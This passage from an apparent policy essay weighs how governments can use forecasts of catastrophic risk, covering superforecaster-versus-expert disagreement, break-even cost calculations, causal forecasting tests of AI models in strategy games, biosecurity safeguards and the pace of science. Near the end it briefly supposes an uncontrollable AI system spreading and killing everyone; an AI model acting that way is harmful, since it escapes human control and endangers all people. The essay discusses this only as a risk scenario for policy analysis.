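The objection is much weaker for questions about extinction, because everyone dies whenever the answer is yes. A catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity can vary in size by at most a factor of ten. But forecasters still have to estimate P(K), and Tetlock and colleagues concede that their methods may lose nearly all their value as events become rarer. The tournaments that made superforecasters famous mostly used questions about events that experts had judged between 10% and 90% likely.

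Tetlock and colleagues make a good objection to the case for precaution, which is that if nobody may judge how likely a disaster is, anyone with a frightening story can block a technology, such as genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo try to prevent this by limiting precaution to systemic dangers that multiply as they spread, such as contagious diseases. This limit excludes car accidents, but someone still has to judge whether harm from AI would spread in the same way.

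A government can combine forecasting with precaution, because precaution means accepting more false alarms. In an illustration by Tetlock and colleagues, superforecasters who want to catch 84% of real threats must accept false alarms in 50% of harmless cases, compared with 67% for ordinary forecasters. To catch 99% of threats, superforecasters must accept false alarms in 90% of harmless cases and ordinary forecasters in 96%. Forecasting skill therefore helps less when a government wants to catch more of the threats. Taleb's camp nonetheless rejects the idea that the two approaches are complementary.

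### Predictions as a source of power

Véliz also objects to the effects of forecasts. On her Substack, in a passage quoted by The Irish Times, she writes that prophets "impose their view of the future on you". She thinks that panic over AI forecasts increases the risk, because frightened people may hand power to anyone who promises safety. Harford retells a story from her book *Prophecy* (2026) about King Louis XI's astrologer, who correctly predicted a death at court. The king planned to execute him and invited him to predict his own death. The astrologer saved his life by answering, without regard to accuracy, that he would die three days before the king.

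This is a good reason to ask who gains from a forecast, but the question applies equally to reassuring forecasts. A developer that wants to avoid regulation gains if the public thinks the danger is negligible. Publishing the questions, methods and full range of answers makes it harder for either side to impose its view. In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018), Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and Hal Arkes hypothesize that tournaments could serve democracy by rewarding people for changing their minds in response to facts. The XPT gives this hypothesis little support, since months of debate hardly changed either group's views.

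Véliz takes the wide spread of forecasts as a sign that people have no idea. The Irish Times contrasts a 30.5% estimate from nine forecasters with the XPT superforecasters' 0.38%. The first figure is for the death of most of humanity by 2200 and the second is for extinction by 2100, so some of the gap comes from the difference in questions. Véliz also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, so she does consider some forecasts better than others.

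### Whose idea of catastrophe?

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argues that the most common definitions of existential risk contain moral views that few people share. Nick Bostrom, for instance, has counted a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. Under that definition, a society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress would fall into the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone. Cremer and Kemp also object that the field's scholars and funders come from a small elite, and they want the public to help decide which risks are worth taking.

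The best answer is to forecast outcomes that nearly everyone wants to avoid. Cremer and Kemp accept that extinction is bad on most moral views, and suggest separating the study of its probability from debates about what humanity should become. Most of the surveys and tournaments already do this by asking about extinction or a number of deaths. This doesn't work for estimates such as Toby Ord's one in six, which cover the loss of humanity's potential, because readers have to know what that potential is before they can judge the number.

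Choosing a policy based on a forecast also depends on values. Cremer and Kemp cite a calculation by Bostrom in which the future could hold 10⁵⁴ people. By that calculation, even if such a future has a 1% chance, reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth far more than saving a billion lives today. When so many lives are at stake, almost any precaution seems justified, however unlikely the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. Cremer and Kemp suggest ignoring risks below some threshold of plausibility, although officials would need at least a rough probability to apply it.

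### When the number changes the decision

A new probability estimate matters for policy if it crosses the point at which a different policy becomes the better choice. Taleb and colleagues ask what difference it would make to raise the estimated probability of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent US president would have done in 2019 if warning signs had raised his estimate of the probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%.

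That point is easy to calculate in a simple case. A measure is worth its cost if

p × r × L > C

where p is the probability of the disaster, r is the share of that probability that the measure removes, L is the loss and C is the cost. Suppose L is the death of eight billion people, each valued at $1 million, with no allowance for future generations. The costs and effects in the next table are invented.

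| | Small measure | Large measure |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1 billion | $10 trillion |
| Share of the risk removed | 1% | 10% |
| Benefit if the risk is 0.4% | $320 billion | $3.2 trillion |
| Benefit if the risk is 3% | $2.4 trillion | $24 trillion |
| Worth its cost if the risk is above | 1 in 80,000 | 1.25% |

The small measure is worth its cost at either estimate, so an official could adopt it without deciding whether the superforecasters or the AI specialists are right. Even Narayanan and Kapoor might agree that it is worthwhile. They remark that a p(doom) of 15% is about a thousand times too high for them to call its holder a techno-optimist. That implies a limit of about 0.015%, which is still 12 times the risk at which the small measure breaks even.

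The large measure is worth its cost at 3% but not at 0.4%. Averaging the two estimates does not settle the matter, because their ordinary average, 1.7%, is above the break-even point and their geometric mean, 1.1%, is below it. No evidence shows which average is more accurate for extinction, so the decision on how to spend $10 trillion would depend on a statistical convention. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning applies most strongly in cases like this.

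An error in r can matter just as much. The large measure would be worth its cost at both estimates if it removed half of the risk, but at neither if it removed only 1%. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that p(doom) doesn't measure what any intervention would achieve. A low estimate may already assume that people will take precautions. If astronomers were certain to find and deflect every dangerous asteroid, the probability of an impact would be almost zero, but cancelling their work for that reason would bring the danger back.

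Moral assumptions can also matter more than the forecast. Cremer and Kemp mention 10¹⁶ as a low estimate of how many people could live in the future if humanity stays on Earth. If each of them also counts for $1 million, the large measure breaks even at a risk of one in 100 million. The decision then depends on how much weight to give people who do not yet exist, not on whether the risk is 0.4% or 3%.

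### Asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war

Other dangers differ in how much evidence is available for estimating them. Estimating asteroid risk comes closest to ordinary risk assessment, but even there a short record can mislead. If an asteroid of a certain size had a 0.4% chance of striking each year, a century-long record would have a 67% chance of showing no strikes. Beard and colleagues explain that records of near misses can improve the estimate.

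Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 2,500 years of pandemic deaths and found that the largest outbreaks dominate the total. The average death toll of past pandemics is therefore a poor guide to the risk of natural ones, though the pattern of extremes is still informative. The record is much less useful for estimating the risk from engineered pathogens, which depends on what laboratories can make and what attackers want.

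Researchers estimating the probability of nuclear war can draw on the bombings of 1945, several close calls and decades of crises. Beard and colleagues describe one method that multiplies the probabilities of four steps from a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to a nuclear war. The researcher who used it said he chose his evidence so as not to seem "alarmist", so even an estimate based on history can depend on how its author wants to appear.

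In the same 2020 review, every source on the danger from AI relied at least partly on opinion. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that AI is a harder case than asteroids. But they make an exception only for purely physical systems, and by that standard governments should also distrust probabilities of nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which differ from the estimates for AI only in degree.

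Estimates of AI risk could improve as smaller accidents accumulate, because researchers could then extrapolate from small losses to large ones, as they do with asteroids. But they would have to assume that AI systems in 2040 will fail in roughly the same ways as those in 2026. Assuming that kind of consistency is much less safe for AI than for asteroids, because AI changes every few months.

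## Which policies do the forecasts support?

A government needs to know more than the size of a risk to decide what to do about it. In the example of the $10 trillion measure, the decision depended on how much of the risk the measure would remove as well as on whether the risk was 0.4% or 3%. Karger and colleagues wanted forecasters to estimate such effects directly, in "risk-mitigation tournaments" where separate teams would predict one another's estimates for each policy. Researchers have since asked experts how safeguards would change the danger from AI and begun to test whether AI systems can predict the effects of an intervention.

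### How much risk a policy removes

The quantity that forecasters need to estimate is the absolute risk reduction:

Absolute risk reduction = risk without the policy − risk with the policy

Karger and colleagues define it this way in their text, although their printed formula reverses the two terms. They prefer it to a relative measure because "halving the risk" can describe reductions of very different sizes. With a population of eight billion, halving a 1-in-1,000 extinction risk prevents 4 million expected deaths, while halving a 1-in-100,000 risk prevents 40,000.

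Forecasters can calculate both terms by filling in a conditional tree twice, once with the policy and once without it. If two teams disagree about a policy, their trees show where they disagree, such as on how likely a border war is or how well the policy would work once a war had started.

Dividing the reduction by the cost measures value for money, but the policy with the best ratio is not always the best choice. The 2022 paper gives an example with three policies. The next table shows their effects, interpreted as percentage points.

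| Cost | Risk removed | Points removed per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 point | 1 |
| $100 million | 2 points | 0.02 |
| $1 billion | 5 points | 0.005 |

The cheapest policy removes by far the most risk per dollar. But a government that has $100 million and can adopt only one policy should choose the second, which removes twice as much risk as the cheapest. The third removes the most risk but is over budget. If the government could combine policies, the first two would cost $101 million and remove three points of risk, provided they did not both block the same route to disaster.

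If the danger in this example is extinction, a government that believed the estimates should also raise its budget cap. Each percentage point of risk represents 80 million expected deaths. Choosing the third policy instead of the second would prevent 240 million expected deaths for another $900 million, or less than $4 each.

### Conditional forecasts and causal forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if a policy happens. A government needs a causal forecast, which gives the probability if someone introduces the policy and changes nothing else. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) write the first as P(Y | X) and the second as P(Y | do(X)). The two differ when a third factor, called a confounder, affects both the policy and the outcome.

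The Forecasting Research Institute convenes panels on nuclear risk and collects conditional forecasts about policies, so nuclear war is a suitable example. Suppose two hostile powers are considering a hotline between their leaders and are much more likely to set one up after a serious crisis. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Next ten years | Chance | Chance of a hotline | Risk of war with hotline | Risk of war without hotline |
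|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious crisis | 20% | 80% | 5% | 10% |
| No serious crisis | 80% | 10% | 0.5% | 1% |

The hotline halves the risk of war whether or not there is a crisis. But two-thirds of the futures with a hotline also have a crisis, so the risk of war given a hotline is 3.5%. Without a hotline it is 1.5%, because most of those futures are calm. A minister who compared the two conditional forecasts would wrongly conclude that hotlines more than double the risk of war. To find the causal effect, she should keep the chance of a crisis at 20% and compare a world where the powers always build the hotline (1.4%) with one where they never do (2.8%). The hotline lowers the risk by 1.4 percentage points.

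The same caution applies to the LEAP survey, in which the median expert put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. These figures do not imply that a law slowing AI down would reduce the risk by eight percentage points. For instance, some of the risk under rapid progress might come from fierce competition between companies, which might continue under the law.

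One remedy is to forecast separately for each value of the confounder, as in the rows of the table. Astral Codex Ten reports that experts at the Forecasting Research Institute regard a causal forecast as basically a combination of conditional ones. Allowing for ten yes-or-no factors would take 1,024 forecasts, which is unreasonable to ask of people but feasible with AI. At least one company tries something similar, though nobody has published a study of how well it works. The method fails if forecasters leave out an important confounder.

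### Asking what would happen if a policy began today

Karger and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy, which is to ask forecasters how the probabilities would change if a policy took effect immediately and everything else stayed the same. Their example is a steep carbon tax. If governments would adopt one only after the sea had covered Florida, a forecast conditional on its adoption would make the tax look useless. If forecasters assume immediate implementation, they do not have to consider when politicians would act or what disaster would persuade them.

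This wording means the question can never resolve, because no government will adopt the policy that day. Organisers therefore have to rely on agreement between teams. The two teams that forecast COVID-19 deaths in 2020 agreed closely about policies but badly underestimated how many people would die. Their agreement modestly supports using such forecasts to choose between policies, but gives much less reason to trust the estimated number of lives saved.

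The wording also excludes political feasibility from the forecast, so a minister has to account for it separately. A treaty that would reduce risk by two points but has a 5% chance of ratification reduces it by 0.1 points on average, less than a domestic rule that would certainly pass and reduce it by 0.2. Karger and colleagues suggest that teams could produce a second ranking that takes politics into account.

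### Can AI systems predict the effects of an intervention?

AI systems that match superforecasters on ordinary questions might still be poor at judging policies. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about 2025. The institute's experts thought current systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but would not guess how the systems compared with an average intelligent person.

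Causal forecasts are harder to test because history happens only once. Researchers have got around this with Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations expand, trade and fight. They can save a game, change one thing, play on and compare the result with the unchanged game.

Lee and colleagues gave AI models a report on a game at turn 60 and asked them to forecast later turns. In some games they switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and in others they added 500 gold to its treasury. All nine models made forecasts closer to what happened in the altered game when they were told about the change. The average improvement was small, between 0.013 and 0.062.

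A check on one of these models, Claude Opus 4.5, was less encouraging. Its Brier score (from 0 to 1, lower is better) was 0.169 for ordinary forecasts and 0.165 when the question contained a condition that changed nothing. When the condition was the real change of government, the score was 0.360, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% to every question. The researchers present these runs as demonstrations that are too small to measure the ability reliably.

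Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, ran a much larger test with 11 models and 475 game worlds. They made 11 kinds of change, such as altering a civilisation's money, research or attitudes to its neighbours, and also made placebo changes that should have had almost no effect. They scored the predicted effects as follows:

Score = 1 − (total error in the predicted effects ÷ total size of the actual effects)

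A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who always predicts no effect scores 0. If a policy reduces risk by two points and a forecaster predicts five, the error is three points and the score is 1 − 3/2 = −0.5.

In the main setting, every model scored below zero, and nine of the 11 scored below −0.3. A minister would have had better estimates by assuming that her actions would have no effect. Most models predicted the direction of an effect better than chance, but often got its size wrong. Depending on the model, 17% to 35% of the predictions with the right direction were more than twice the actual effect. The models also changed their forecasts about as much after placebo changes as after real ones.

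Skill at forecasting events was a poor guide to skill at predicting effects. GPT-5.6 Sol was among the better models at forecasting events in the game, yet it scored −0.60 on the size of effects. When Li and colleagues gave it tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities, its score rose to 0.13. Because of chance, even a forecaster with perfect knowledge of the game would have scored only about 0.39. The improvement suggests that the model lacked knowledge of how the game works more than the ability to reason about it, but nobody could write a comparable manual for an arms race or an AI takeover.

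The same researchers tested whether advice from AI models helped another AI system play a game. Overall, the advice widened the range of good plans. The player had treated a possible loss as certain, and one model's advice corrected this mistake and saved two cities. Another model's advice was to raise taxes and reduce research to pay for defences against an attack that never came.

Li and colleagues warn that results from the game do not validate policy advice for human societies. The game's civilisations follow fixed programs, whereas people's responses to policies are not programmed. But governments could easily use the placebo test. An official who asks an AI system to estimate a policy's effect could also ask it about a measure that cannot have one. If the system predicts a similar effect for both, she should ignore the estimate.

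### Safeguards against AI-assisted epidemics

Forecasters have put more specific numbers on AI abilities and safeguards in biology than in any other field. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to forecast the risk of an epidemic that people cause, deliberately or by accident, and that kills more than 100,000. The XPT's threshold for a catastrophe is far higher, at about 800 million deaths.

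In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert forecast for 2028 gave such an epidemic a baseline probability of 0.3% a year. The forecast rose to 1.5% assuming that large language models had acquired several abilities, including matching a leading team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Participants also considered various safeguards.

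A safeguard that cancelled the whole increase would reduce the annual risk by 1.2 percentage points. Each epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, so the safeguard would prevent at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. If a government values each life at $1 million, as in the earlier examples, the safeguard is worth at least $1.2 billion a year. Its value could be much higher if the epidemics were larger. This calculation doesn't depend on an estimate of extinction risk, so a government could support such safeguards without taking a side in the dispute between superforecasters and AI specialists.

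The fivefold increase is a conditional forecast, however. A world in which language models match top virologists by 2028 would probably have other advanced technology too. Some of it, such as more automated laboratories, could help attackers, and some, such as faster vaccine design, could help defenders. The 1.2-point increase therefore combines the effect of the models with the effects of whatever else participants imagined, and a safeguard on the models might reduce the risk by more or less than 1.2 points.

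The company Active Site has since tested one link in the chain with a randomised trial of how access to language models affects people's laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters to predict the results. Its paper *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters were more accurate than experts in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and the estimates moved much closer together.

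That agreement contrasts with the XPT, where four months of debate hardly changed either group's median. Participants in the later study saw one another's forecasts as well as the trial's results, so either could have brought them together. But the contrast is what we would expect if the XPT groups failed to agree mainly because they lacked new evidence. This suggests that governments should fund more such trials, which cost little compared with most of the policies they could inform.

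Participants also said they would expect an outbreak to be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found that language models made people five times as capable. That would raise the experts' baseline from 0.3% a year to 0.6%. They evidently thought that laboratory skill was only one of several obstacles for an attacker. A government could use such a forecast to decide in advance which trial result would trigger stricter controls. The original trial dates from mid-2025 and AI has advanced a good deal since, so the trial should become less reassuring unless someone repeats it.

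### The MIT survey of 272 experts

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed experts about a wider range of dangers. The trade publication IDM reports that MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and published the results in June 2026. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. The panel completed three rounds in late 2025.

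The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons, would cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. They then repeated the estimates, assuming cost-effective measures to reduce the risks.

| | Without further measures | With cost-effective measures |
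|---|---|---|
| Risks above 10% | 18 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Risks above 5% | At least 18 | All 24 |

The five risks that stayed above 10% were dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

These results support acting on AI risk, but they are a poor guide to which actions to take. The experts judged a package of measures, so the totals do not show what any single law would achieve. A risk that stays above 10% may even be the best target for spending. If measures cut one danger from 40% to 12% and another from 11% to 6%, the first would still be on the list of five, even though it fell by 28 percentage points and the second by only 5.

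The definition of catastrophe also covers very unequal harms. A single severe hurricane can cause over $100 billion in losses, yet governments do not treat hurricanes as threats to human survival. IDM notes that many risk-management frameworks call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". That standard seems reasonable for a million deaths, but an official who applied it to every loss of $100 billion would have to call many ordinary dangers intolerable.

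When the experts each named their top three concerns, weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice but appeared on only 26.8% of lists. Centralisation of power came next, at 23.5%. An official therefore could not claim that experts agree on which AI risk should come first.

The experts considered the public and the users of AI most vulnerable, but gave the main responsibility for acting to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The study recommends regulation, liability, mandatory insurance and transparency, so that the public does not bear the costs. It also warns of an "accountability sink", where so many organisations share responsibility that none of them accepts it. These recommendations rest on a judgement about fairness as well as on the forecasts.

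### Should governments speed up science?

Choosing one group of forecasters over another can reverse the advice on a policy. In the most fully worked example, *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, the economist Matt Clancy (2024) asks whether speeding up science would be good, given that discoveries that improve health and income could also help terrorists design viruses. Setting extinction aside, he estimates with his preferred model that a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

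Clancy tests this against the XPT. In the main tournament, participants estimated the chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. The median estimates were 0.25% by 2030, 1.5% by 2050 and 4% by 2100 for superforecasters, and 1.22%, 8% and 10.25% by the same years for domain experts. If the risk was constant within each period, these figures imply the following yearly risks.

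| Period | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2030 | 0.03% | 0.15% |
| 2030–2050 | 0.06% | 0.36% |
| 2050–2100 | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Both groups expected the yearly risk to at least double after 2030, which fits Clancy's idea of a coming "time of perils" when engineered viruses become easier to make. The experts' estimates then fall sevenfold, and the two groups agree about the risk after 2050. This pattern is only approximate, because medians for different dates can come from different people, but it suggests that the groups disagreed mainly about the next few decades.

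For pandemics that civilisation survives, Clancy finds that the benefits of science outweigh the costs whichever group is right. The costs would be greater only if the new dangers caused more than about 12 million extra deaths in an average year, or 0.15% of humanity. Both groups' estimates fall well short of that threshold. Even at the experts' highest yearly risk, 0.36%, each pandemic would have to kill about 42% of humanity to reach it.

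The case for faster science changes once extinction risk is included. Clancy calculates that the experts' estimates imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of his model, using the experts' figures, anyone who thinks the future is worth more than 100 years of present human welfare should not want to accelerate science. If the extinction risk were 140 times lower and nothing else in the model changed, that limit would be about 14,000 years. The choice between the two groups' estimates would then affect the conclusion only for people whose valuation of the future falls between those limits. With either estimate, someone who cares mainly about people alive today and their grandchildren would favour faster science, and someone who gives full weight to the next million years might oppose it.

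Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but the XPT's resolved questions do not show whether he is right. He also had to infer how much a faster pace of research would add to the danger from engineered pathogens, because participants estimated only the danger itself.

Faster progress could also shorten the dangerous period. Clancy describes a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020) in which richer societies spend more on safety, so that faster growth raises the yearly risk but reduces the number of risky years. Suppose a 20-year period has a yearly risk of 0.36%, for a total of 7.0%. If faster progress raised the yearly risk to 0.4% but shortened the period to 15 years, the total would fall to 5.8%. But if AI is going to produce good defences against engineered viruses anyway, accelerating biology could raise the total risk by giving attackers new tools before those defences are ready.

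A government might hope to speed up only the safe parts of science. The mathematician John von Neumann thought in 1955 that any separation of useful technologies from harmful ones would probably break down within a decade. Clancy replies that a few years could now be very valuable if AI is about to transform society. Money for vaccines or for detecting new outbreaks is easier to defend than money for faster research in general, because the case for it does not depend on choosing between forecasts that differ 140-fold.

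### Acting on short-run forecasts and revising

If long-run forecasts are so uncertain, a government could rely mainly on short-run ones and change its policies as new ones arrive. Karger and colleagues argue for this with their model of usefulness, which multiplies a forecast's accuracy by its timeliness (how much time it leaves to act). For a forecast T years ahead,

Usefulness = d^√T × (log₁₀ √(1 + T) + 0.1)

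The first factor is accuracy, where d is again 0.75 for ordinary scoring and 0.9 for reciprocal scoring. The second is timeliness, which rises quickly, then levels off.

| Years ahead | Timeliness | Usefulness if d = 0.75 | Usefulness if d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| 24 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.45 |

Usefulness peaks at about 6 years when d is 0.75 and about 24 years when d is 0.9. When d is 0.9, the usefulness of any forecast between 10 and 50 years ahead is within 7% of the peak. So even on the paper's own assumptions, better feedback would make a wide range of horizons useful instead of favoring one.

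Both curves are guesses, and a single timeliness curve cannot suit every policy. The paper notes that a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous might reduce risk within months, while money for AI safety research or carbon capture would take much longer to have an effect. A five-year forecast could therefore leave ample time for the ban to work but too little for the research.

A 2021 theoretical study of prediction by Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen gives the idea some independent support. As Karger and colleagues describe it, the study found that across a wide range of simulated conditions, policymakers could use short-run forecasts instead of long-run ones with acceptable losses, as long as they could still adjust their decisions when new data arrived. Karger and colleagues conclude that humanity's survival may be better understood as a series of challenges lasting five to ten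 years each than as one challenge lasting a century. They advise policymakers to rely most on forecasts one to three years ahead, to use reciprocally scored forecasts for years four to ten, and to be wary of anything much longer. They also advise extra caution when forecasts of the same event change more than the news justifies.

The XPT's estimates suggest that a government could have put off the $10 trillion measure until 2030, and watched for warning signs in the meantime, with very little added risk. The AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI at 3% by 2100 but only 0.02% by 2030, so less than a hundredth of the risk fell in the first eight years. Superforecasters placed an even smaller share of the risk before 2030.

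This reasoning has two weaknesses. The estimates date from 2022, and AI has since advanced faster than most participants expected, so more of the danger may come early. The last chance to prevent a catastrophe could also come years before it happens. If an uncontrollable AI system spread in 2031 and killed everyone in 2045, a forecast of extinction in the 2040s would be correct, but a government that waited until 2035 to reconsider its policy would be too late.

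Planning to revise a policy later therefore works much better for some policies than for others. A government can drop a testing requirement within a year if it turns out to be useless, and can tighten it if trials show that new models help people make pathogens. But once a developer has published a powerful model for anyone to download, no government can recall the copies.
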